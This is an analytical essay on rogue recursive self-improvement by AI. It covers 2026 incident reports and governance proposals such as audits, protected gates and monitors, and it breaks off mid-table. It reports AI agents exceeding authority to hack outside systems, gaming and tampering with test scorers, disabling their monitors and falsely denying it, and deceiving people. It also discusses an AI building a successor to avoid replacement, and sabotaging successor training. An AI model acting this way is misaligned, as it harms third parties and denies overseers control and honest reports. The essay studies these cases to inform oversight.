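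If alignment were easier than Salib thinks, an AI would improve itself sooner, but people would probably have solved alignment too. Salib worries most about an AI improving itself before alignment is solved. A narrow system could be superb at AI research, as a chess engine is at chess, without understanding its own situation, and nothing would hold it back.

Competition could still push AI systems into a race that none of them would choose alone. Salib thinks they might avoid it better than people have, because they could show each other their code or reason that an exact copy will make the same choice, and because there would be few of them at first. He also suggests that they might stop people from building more capable AI by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. An AI that did this to prevent recursive self-improvement would still be acting outside its developer's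 control.

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't align them. Salib doesn't need the first assumption, and argues that alignment is difficult instead of assuming it.

### Why an AI might go ahead anyway

How cautious an AI should be about building a successor depends on what it loses by waiting. Suppose it expects to achieve 80% of its goal if it stays as it is. A successor that shares the goal would achieve all of it, and one that doesn't would achieve none. The AI should then build a successor only if it is more than 80% sure that the successor will share its goal. But suppose there is also a 90% chance that its developer will soon replace it with a model that has other aims, and that building a successor could prevent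 this. Staying as it is would then achieve only 8% of the goal on average (10% of 80%), so it should build the successor even if it thinks the chance of the successor sharing its goal is one in ten.

This is the most serious problem for Salib's argument, because companies replace their models every few months. The fictional Agent-4 was in this position when it escaped, because its developer was about to replace it with a safer model. Coordination among AI systems wouldn't help much, because the threat comes from the developer. AI systems could reassure each other by sharing their code only if they could understand it, which for neural networks means solving the same problem of working out a system's aims from its weights.

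Human behavior also weakens the argument. The people who run AI companies understand the danger, and several have called for a slowdown, but they continue to build more capable models. If competition can lead people to take a risk they understand, it could lead an AI to do the same.

An AI might also improve itself without solving alignment in general. People take medicines and learn new skills without much fear of becoming someone else. An AI could get faster chips, better tools or better notes, check after each small change that its aims were the same, and undo the change if they weren't. It could also use short-lived copies that delete themselves when a job is finished. Salib answers that the safer changes are less likely to bring large gains, and that a system whose goals have drifted wouldn't want to undo the change. Bostrom had also warned that running a mind much faster could change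 its priorities. Still, each round of modest changes could make the next one easier to check, so Salib's argument seems to rule out one large, reckless change better than a series of small ones.

An AI that sees the danger may not act on it, either. Salib noted that GPT-4 could readily explain why one AI should fear another, although it was not very good at AI research. That fits the order in the top row of the table. Since then, models have become much better at AI research, and tens of thousands of Anthropic's agents do research and engineering for the company, whose main product is their successor. On the whole, they evidently don't hold back. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction that progress would level off at about human ability, because that prediction concerned AI systems that make their own decisions. But it suggests that these agents either have no lasting goals that a successor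 would threaten, or give such goals little weight when assigned work.

An AI might also regard its successor as itself. Salib argues that this makes no difference, because the new system may not share the AI's goals whether the AI edits its own weights or trains new ones. That is right for an AI that cares only about achieving a particular outcome. It is less convincing for one that cares about the survival of something descended from it, as parents do even though they know their children will disagree with them. An agent whose only goal is to finish this afternoon's task has even less to fear, because it has no long-term plans for a successor to upset.

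Salib has shown that having a goal doesn't automatically lead an AI to improve itself. His argument is most convincing for an AI with long-term goals, a secure position and good judgement. Today's agents mostly have short tasks and, if they expect anything, expect to be replaced often. Tests also find that their judgement lags behind their other abilities. Salib concedes, in an interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, that companies are deliberately building systems that are good at improving AI. Self-improvement that would be unlikely to start by accident could therefore start because someone built a system for it.

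### Exceeding authority to finish a task

An agent can also begin an unapproved loop without a general goal of becoming more capable. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to raise a small model's test score by Friday. The agent uses up its compute allowance and takes another team's spare chips. It trains a better model, finds that the new model writes better training data than the agent does, and hands the next round of training over to the new model. If the new model does the same, this is rogue RSI on a small scale, even though every step served the engineer's request.

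Salib's reasons for caution wouldn't stop this agent, since it never considers whether to build a successor with goals of its own. The classical argument applies to it only weakly. It gets more resources because this task needs them, and it would have stopped if the task had been easier. This makes its behaviour easier to prevent, because a firm limit on chips or a task it can finish may be enough. It also makes the behaviour more likely, because developers train agents to persist and then give them hard problems.

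The agents would also have needed a motive to start the small rogue deployments that METR considered plausible, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had one. But an agent could have a motive to run without permission and none to improve itself. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about which motives agents act on, as far as people can reconstruct those motives.

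### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Chris Painter, METR's president, described what happened to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 (12%) joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 (7%) took part in breaking into Hugging Face. These figures don't count any agents that knew about the board or the attack but didn't join.

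Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unusually automated attack had hit it. The attack did limited immediate damage. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own monitor raised the alarm three days after the announcement, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, which remains the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI has found.

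The best evidence about motive comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the trouble began when one agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a new message board. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the answers look honest, because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheats. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face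 was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or shared computers and passwords.

Painter told the senators that the attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. That goal was to get away with cheating on a test, not to gain power. The concealment Painter described was aimed mostly at the scoring program. When the investigators searched for attempts to deceive people, they found few. A typical example of the worst attempts was a harmful code change with a misleading description.

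As a group, the agents got better at cheating by sharing methods and building on each other's work, but this was not self-improvement because they did not train a successor or change any model's weights. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gain information for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the strong drive to keep going that both the classical argument and Salib's would predict. But agents running on the same model might not distinguish themselves from their copies, and some already expected to be disqualified.

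The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after those dates. OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed to leave out the extent of the security breach. The investigators therefore had much more evidence about the attack on Hugging Face than about the takeover of OpenAI's research computers. The takeover matters more for self-improvement because an agent could train a model on those computers. Within these limits, the evidence is unusually good. Except where the investigators noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

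The case also differs from two earlier ones involving Claude, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to leave their test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes a cyber-espionage campaign in which people directed Claude, although it carried out most of the operations itself. In the other case, Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment after a simulated user told it to, and it didn't go on to attack anyone. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

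### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the limits of what the models could do.

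In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in about one in five Mythos 5 runs and one in 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But the actions weren't independent, because most came from a single agent's sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public site for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

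AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's own systems.

According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody had told it either to deceive people or not to, and in several runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

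This wasn't self-improvement either, because the models stayed the same. Later agents benefited from accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, the false identities are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. They would still show that an agent can do serious things to real people because it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

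Stokel-Walker reports two opposing interpretations of the agents' behaviour in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees it as reward hacking, an old problem in which a system finds a shortcut that satisfies its instructions but not their purpose. Like Salvaggio, she objects to describing this as going rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, is more worried that agents repeatedly chose routes nobody had authorised. He says that companies still can't prevent this, even though they stand to gain billions by doing so, and that it happens with models from more than one company.

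Mitchell and Hobbhahn could both be right, because Mitchell is explaining where the behaviour comes from and Hobbhahn is asking whether anyone can reliably stop it. The runs in which agents had a workable solution are some evidence against the idea that they misbehave only when they have no other choice. But neither view requires an agent to want more capability for its own sake, and Hobbhahn thinks the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

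### A wiki, a Medicare portal and two monitors

Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. On 26 May they began making some of their edits under a name that imitated one of the site's administrators. Nobody knows why, but they may have been trying to keep the board running or copying earlier edits on the site. OpenAI apparently knew about the activity for months before it became public. The wiki let agents share answers, but nothing in Moody's account suggests that they used it to train or change a model.

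In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach wasn't self-improvement, because getting into a data portal doesn't make a model more capable. It also isn't evidence that the agent was inclined to improve itself, since an agent might enter a portal for any task that seems to need the data.

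OpenAI was quicker to publish two cases from October in which agents weakened the systems meant to monitor them. In the first, on 3 October, the agent that had been told not to send chat messages switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It was based on GPT-6.1 Sol. If the alerts arrived as chat messages, the agent may have been following the instruction very literally. Three days later, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't, as The Korea Times reported. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off.

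OpenAI disclosed these cases on 20 October and said it had no satisfying explanation for them. It didn't count them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That is fair in terms of damage, but the cases may matter more for rogue RSI than the ranking suggests. People are unlikely to stop a self-improvement loop they can't observe, and these agents were doing ordinary coding inside the company rather than taking a hacking test.

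Neither agent improved itself or built a successor. The false denial looks like the clearest sign of a hidden aim in any of these incidents, but the agent might have removed the monitor by accident along with the code it was replacing, then described its own work incorrectly, as models sometimes do. An agent trying to avoid monitoring could have left the same record. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) notes that the agents weakened the monitoring while carrying out tasks, which fits both explanations.

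### What would reveal a motive

An agent whose goal was to improve itself would presumably try even when its task didn't call for it. It might start a training run during a job unrelated to training, or keep the extra chips after the job was finished. None of the agents in these incidents did anything like this. In the two incidents that investigators have examined most closely, the agents' actions make sense as attempts to pass a test.

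This is only weak evidence that such a desire doesn't exist. In a test lasting a few days, an agent that wants to pass and an agent that wants more power in the long run would both look for passwords, computers and ways around the rules. An agent that hid its aims well might never appear in an incident report. The known cases also aren't a fair sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that many others may never become public.

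In the written version of *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter also asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the leading models can do. More incident reports would show how often agents exceed their authority, but not necessarily why.

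To find out why agents break rules, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Investigators could then repeat an incident, changing one thing at a time. If agents stop breaking the rules when the task becomes solvable, they were probably trying to finish it. If they keep looking for chips and passwords when the task no longer requires them, the classical argument becomes much more plausible. Even a clear result wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that recognises the repeat as a test could behave differently.

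Investigators have so far relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work. The Hugging Face investigators used it to learn why agents had joined the attack, though it isn't always a faithful account of what produced an action. This reasoning may not stay readable. When a senator asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they couldn't fully understand. Hobbhahn told the senators that people could train other models to translate it, but called that a very brittle solution.

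## Guardrails inside the company

A developer can prevent an unapproved training run without knowing why an agent would start one. It can limit which machines the agent may use, check what its own chips are doing, and keep the weights where agents can't copy them. These measures work whether the agent has hidden aims or is trying too hard to pass a test. They take time, though, and several work only if staff still understand the research they approve.

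Much of this exists only on paper. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) launched its RSI project in August. At the time, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the project, said nobody was quite sure which forms of governance or control would work.

### Four minimum measures

In an April 2025 paper, Clymer and colleagues recommended four measures. Before agents automate most of a company's research, the company should understand the safety-critical parts of that research and be able to detect serious misuse of compute. Before agents can rapidly improve to the point of having catastrophic abilities, it should also tell its government about dangerous new capabilities and secure its software against theft. The paper offers these two thresholds as a nonbinding shared reference for researchers and policymakers, and warns that most safety practices take more than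 two years to prepare.

At the time, the trend suggested that agents might manage week-long software tasks by early 2027. METR's later figures point to an earlier date. If the time horizon has kept doubling at the same rate since March, it passed forty hours around October. A company that began preparing when the paper came out would still have months of work left.

Detecting misuse of compute is the most direct defence against an unapproved training run. Clymer and colleagues also want companies to notice agents that spend a lot of running time on other things, such as research into defeating oversight. They suggest monitors, compute limits on experiments, and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. A company could match every job to an approval that lists its purpose, chips and end date, and stop any job without a match. This would also catch the faulty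 scheduler that runs an approved loop for 50 rounds instead of five. It would add little work to large runs, but it would slow researchers who now start small experiments without asking anyone.

Agents that administer a company's computers may also control the tools meant to monitor them. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster by the time a monitor raised the alarm in July. Clymer and colleagues say the tools must withstand models that try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. A company can partly meet this requirement by metering its chips from equipment on which agents have no accounts. Some small runs would still escape notice, but those are the least dangerous.

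Securing the weights prevents a copy of the model from leaving the company and continuing to improve itself elsewhere. This has to work the first time, because nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Clymer and colleagues want the weights protected against well-funded attackers, dishonest employees and the AI systems themselves. They expect this to take years and to require far more security than leading companies have now. It would also slow research, since many researchers need some access to the weights to do their jobs.

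They also concede that keeping AI software secret has social downsides. Wider access spreads the benefits, makes power less concentrated and may help people defend themselves against misuse. They still favour caution once models can quickly gain catastrophic abilities, at least until society can withstand the attacks that such models would make possible. This seems right, if only because a company that has kept its weights secure can still release them later.

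Disclosure to government gives someone outside the company a chance to act if the company can't or won't, though it doesn't block any of the four routes by itself. It takes almost no research time. Clymer and colleagues want it to cover models that a company uses only internally, which government institutes did not test when their paper appeared. Governments could test those models continuously and interview technical staff, but they might need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

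A company that decides for itself what is serious enough to report can easily report too little, and the existing rules allow this. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists incident reporting and controls on internal training among the gaps in regulation.

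The remaining recommendation is the most demanding: people should understand the safety-critical details, including how the company trains a model, how its safeguards work and how its risk experiments reached their results. Staff would inspect training data and check experimental code for signs of sabotage. This is the main defence against approval becoming a formality, and against an approved run producing a result that nobody approved. It could also slow work down more than the other three measures combined, because people read much more slowly than agents write.

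Limiting the requirement to safety-critical details makes it more realistic, but somebody has to decide which details those are, and a harmful change to the training data can look like routine cleaning. Staff may also wrongly believe that they understand a system.

### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose to find out by examining them. They were worried partly by a trend in code review, which they measured in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with traceable AI use and by 54% for other changes. Yet the share of those other changes that received a formal human review stayed at roughly 80%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, and review in public repositories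 may not resemble review inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training method or the results of an experiment. The research may consist of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call the people responsible at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find a file but not to analyse it or answer a question. Only one person needs to be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the research.

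The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the team stops development, and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. An appeal does not lift the pause. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and has to roll back what it has already released.

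One of their fictional cases shows what such an exam could find. A team has built a system that trains many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best. The team lead explains the design well and says that the system excludes any run that ends early. An auditor asks to see the code that does this. The code instead gives unfinished runs the median score for every test they never took, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether one ever has. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change and all the usual measures of code quality looked good.

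Auditors can't examine everything, but they can detect a widespread problem from a random sample. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 5%, auditors would need 90, so Bodkin and colleagues would also select work that shows warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output. These figures assume that audits catch every failure they examine. If they caught only half, auditors would need 35 audits instead of 17 at the 25% failure rate.

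The audits themselves take relatively little work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. The larger burden is intentional, since teams could no longer produce research faster than they can understand it. A company would be tempted to weaken the exam when a competitor pulls ahead, or to choose lenient auditors. Bodkin and colleagues answer that governments could eventually make the audits compulsory and take the choice of auditor away from the company.

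People can understand a system and still be wrong about it, which is a harder problem. In another fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. When questioned, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes the audit, with recommendations, because the engineer knows what was done and recognises the weakness in it. Audits therefore guard against losing track of research, but not against bad research. Nobody has tried them at a leading company, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that a pilot that found no failures could mean either that the staff were well informed or that the exam was too easy.

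### Whether AI could do the reviewing

A company could avoid most of these delays by having another AI system review the work, and to some extent this already happens. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first one produced. People were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier.

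Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an addition to human understanding but not as a replacement for it. Nobody has shown that AI review is adequate on its own, and even the researchers and companies who want to fully automate AI research acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem. The monitoring system is also software that somebody has to understand before anyone can rely on it. A company that lets people stop reading code may also find it hard to reverse that decision. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and became worse at reading and debugging the code.

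More direct evidence comes from RSI Control Arena, a set of tests in which an agent covertly sabotages the training of a successor. Pu and colleagues report that some sabotage succeeded without lowering performance on the assigned task. Monitors caught more sabotage when they could read the agent's reasoning, but still missed some. Adding AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

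The main reason to keep human reviewers is that people and models fail in different ways, so a flaw has to get past both. The lack of proof that AI review is safe is a weaker reason, because nobody has proved that human review is adequate either. The bugs that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught had already got past the company's existing checks. The case for human reviewers will weaken if models become so much better at reviewing that people rarely notice anything the models miss. Bodkin and colleagues would drop the requirement for human oversight given a strong enough case that a system was safe without it, and Clymer and colleagues likewise allow AI to assess safety evidence if there is a compelling reason to trust it.

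### Tests and permissions that the system can't change

An AI system must not be able to alter its own review, no matter who conducts it. A system that can edit the test used to select its changes can raise its score without improving its abilities, and one that can edit its own permissions can bypass every other limit. The agents that switched off security alerts and removed a monitor in October should not have been able to do either.

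Several groups have concluded that a system able to propose a lasting change should not also have the authority to approve it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates the two powers. Pu and colleagues would let a system suggest a new safeguard, but would keep final approval, the power to grant permissions and the means of recovery outside anything it can modify. They infer this design from cases of tampering and note that it still needs testing in use.

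*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally for the rule. A program that can rewrite a safeguard can remove it, so safeguards must sit outside everything the program can write to. The paper concludes that only human and institutional oversight currently meets this condition. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because ordinary software can enforce many limits if it runs on machines the system can't reach. In *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), for example, language models propose new designs for a trading agent, while code that no proposal can edit enforces the risk limits and keeps the accounts.

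The same work recommends that one group set the goal and the limits, another build the system that proposes changes, and a reviewer independent of both have the power to promote a change or halt the process. Reviewers slip into rubber-stamping more easily when most proposals succeed, so it matters that the existing design was kept in 42% of the decisions in the experiment. The experiment did not test human sign-off.

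Protected gates also make mistakes. In 1.2% of decisions, a gate accepted a new design that made the agent worse on the full performance measure. If the errors were independent, a loop with 50 such decisions would have about a 45% chance of accepting at least one bad change, and later designs would build on it. A gate therefore needs a way to undo its earlier decisions.

Guardrails also need testing. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write software and revise their own written rules, with a person approving every revision. Some of the gates stopped working without anyone noticing, for reasons such as stray spaces or an input that contained more than one item. The paper recommends having someone other than the author test each gate. People could trace the failures because every rule had a recorded author, reason and approver. But the amount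 of human work did not fall by itself as the system improved, so a company shouldn't plan on approvals taking less work with practice.

These rules rarely slow routine work. Their main drawback is that the company can't simply adopt new tests written by agents, even though agents may be the best available authors. When the tests become too easy for a model, it has to wait for people to approve harder ones.

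### Safety evidence expires

Developers increasingly explain why they think a system is safe in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that retraining, new data, new scaffolding or a new tool can each invalidate that evidence. It recommends a living safety case, in which every piece of evidence has a date and a link to the system version it describes, and developers compare each new version with the last.

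Even a harmless-looking update can weaken a model's safety training, as fine-tuning on benign data did in research cited by Pu and colleagues. The insecure habit in the Hyperagents experiment persisted through clean tasks but disappeared when the researchers used tests that explicitly penalised it. Repeating a general test may therefore miss an inherited problem that a more specific test would find.

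Safety evidence also becomes outdated when a system revises the method used to produce its successors. If a company has tested ten successors and found all of them safe, it has some reason to trust the method that produced them. After the revision, it loses most of that reason, and its tests may become much less useful too. Pu and colleagues want companies to recheck their oversight procedures after such a revision, not just the latest model.

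Retesting everything at every step would be slow, and testing only what a change is likely to affect is difficult because the effects of changing a neural network are hard to predict. Comparing each model only with its predecessor is quicker but can miss a gradual decline in safety. If each version misbehaves 2% more often than the last and reviewers accept it as "about as safe", the tenth successor will misbehave about 22% more often than the original. Also comparing each version with a fixed baseline from several generations back would reveal the decline with little extra testing.

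### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has combined many of these measures into one system. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) say they think existing methods are inadequate because nuclear power, aviation and finance all rely on people being able to understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible, and RSI undermines all of these. They don't expect a moratorium to solve the problem, because every leading developer would have to join and somebody would have to verify that they had.

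Under their proposal, the AI system doing the research works in an isolated environment and can affect the outside world only through a gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It records every action, allows only the kinds of operation people have approved in advance, and can stop any action immediately. This prevents the system from proposing one thing and doing another, so the gateway is a strong defence against unapproved training runs and a model copying its own weights.

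Before each project, human researchers sort the actions they expect into risk tiers. Routine actions go ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing how the company trains or evaluates the next model, need a written justification and a human signature. The tiers largely determine how much staff time the system requires. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and spending five minutes on each of just 0.1% of them would take over 500 full-time staff.

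One monitoring model, from the same provider as the research model, checks every action before it happens. Ginns and colleagues think only a model of similar ability could do this, but the monitor might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. A second monitor, from a different AI company, must therefore approve every non-routine action and checks a sample of the rest. It reports to an independent panel outside the company, which reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. A copy of the gateway's records is kept outside the company so that neither the research model nor its developer can secretly change them.

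Either monitor can freeze a run on its own judgement. Only a person on the external panel can lift the freeze, and nobody inside the company can overrule that person. This rule is the strictest part of the proposal and probably the one companies would resist most. A monitor that wrongly froze a run once in every million decisions would have caused more than 1,000 freezes at Anthropic in August, or over 30 a day, and a panel member would have had to lift each one. But if executives could lift a freeze, they would be most tempted to do so when a competitor was ahead. The delays would be easier to tolerate if the panel were on call day and night and each freeze stopped only one run, not the whole company.

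The second monitor is also awkward because it would let a competitor's model read a company's most valuable research. Ginns and colleagues recognise that companies would have to agree to this or the law would have to compel them. Even then, a monitor from a different provider could make the same mistakes as the first. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which some exploits got past a panel of reviewers that shared no members with the original panel.

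Every successor needs human sign-off before the company creates it or puts it to work. If a new model arrives every two months, a week of review makes each generation about 12% longer. Once a generation takes only a week, the same review doubles its length, so the review slows the loop proportionally more as the loop speeds up. The explosion in the earlier equations required doubling times that kept shrinking toward zero. If every doubling needs a new successor and a week's review, no doubling can take less than a week, so the explosion doesn't occur.

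That still allows a doubling every week, which nobody could follow. The brake also weakens if successors arrive in larger steps, or if better scaffolding makes the system more capable without new weights. To cover the second case, the company would have to treat a major change in scaffolding as a new successor. The people signing must also understand what they are approving. Ginns and colleagues specify who has to sign, and the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would check whether the signers have that understanding.

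Ginns and colleagues tested their proposed structure against five hypothetical incidents, each resembling something that AI systems have done in experiments. It stopped three before they took effect and failed to stop the other two in time. The test was a thought exercise, so it didn't show how the structure would perform with real software that can break and reviewers who get tired. How much the two failures matter depends on whether people could reverse the damage. With complete records, engineers can trace and undo a bad change to code, but they can't take back model weights that have been copied outside the company.

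### One change, from request to approval

This invented case shows how the measures above could fit together. An agent helping to prepare a company's next model proposes to replace a quarter of the human-written programming examples in the training data with examples that the current model writes and a program scores. On a small trial model, the change raised the coding score from 60% to 64%.

The agent files a request that describes the change, the trial results, the compute needed and how to undo the change. The gateway records the request, and the agent can't edit the training code itself. Before the project began, the researchers assigned any change to a successor's training to the highest risk tier, so the agent can't influence how closely people review it.

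The company's monitor flags nothing. The second provider's monitor detects that the agent also wrote part of the scoring program, so the agent helped design the test of its own proposal. An engineer replaces that program with one the agent can't edit. A separate evaluation team then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and runs both on tests the agent has never seen.

The coding score rises by three points instead of four. But the model trained on the new examples writes programs that pass the checks without doing the job on 5% of tasks, compared with 2% for the other model. The team finds that some of the new examples cheat in the same way and had received full marks. After the engineers remove them and repeat the trial, the gain is two points and the cheating rate is back to 2%.

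An engineer, rather than the agent, now writes the case for the change and links each claim to the exact version of the data behind it. Auditors happen to select the work, and they ask the engineers to explain, without AI help, how the filter recognises a cheating example. The engineers can explain this, but they are less sure how the filter handles a little-used programming language, so the auditors give them a conditional pass and a deadline for finding out.

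The head of training and an independent safety reviewer then sign an approval for one training run, with a named dataset, a fixed number of chips and an end date. The gateway stops any job that doesn't match the approval. The change has taken eight working days, though the agent could have made it in an afternoon, and it produces half the improvement the agent predicted.

The signatures don't yet allow anyone to use the finished model. Results from a small model may not hold for a large one, so the evaluation team runs new tests on the successor and compares it with its predecessor and an older baseline. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides whether it may take over the research. If the company later wants the successor to write the training examples, the old approval no longer applies, because a different model would be producing the data.

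## Thresholds, red lines and enforcement from outside the company

A company's internal approvals and tests work only while its executives choose to keep them. A capability threshold is a promise that executives make, before they are under pressure, to tighten safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of ability.

A threshold needs something to measure, a level on that measure, a promised response and someone to judge whether a model has reached the level. For example, a company might promise to stop training when an outside laboratory finds that a model can complete 90% of a fixed set of research tasks. Each part can fail on its own. The tasks may have little to do with the danger, 90% may be too high, the company may only review the training instead of stopping it, and the laboratory may depend on the company for its income.

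### What three companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest extended progress it has seen under those conditions, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

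Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a developer normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale. At double the rate, effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't double the rate of progress.

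The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it either is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches Critical, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes and criticises the two tests for Critical.

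The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate levels for accelerating and automating AI development. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same total cost.

| | Automation | Acceleration | Promised response |
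|---|---|---|---|
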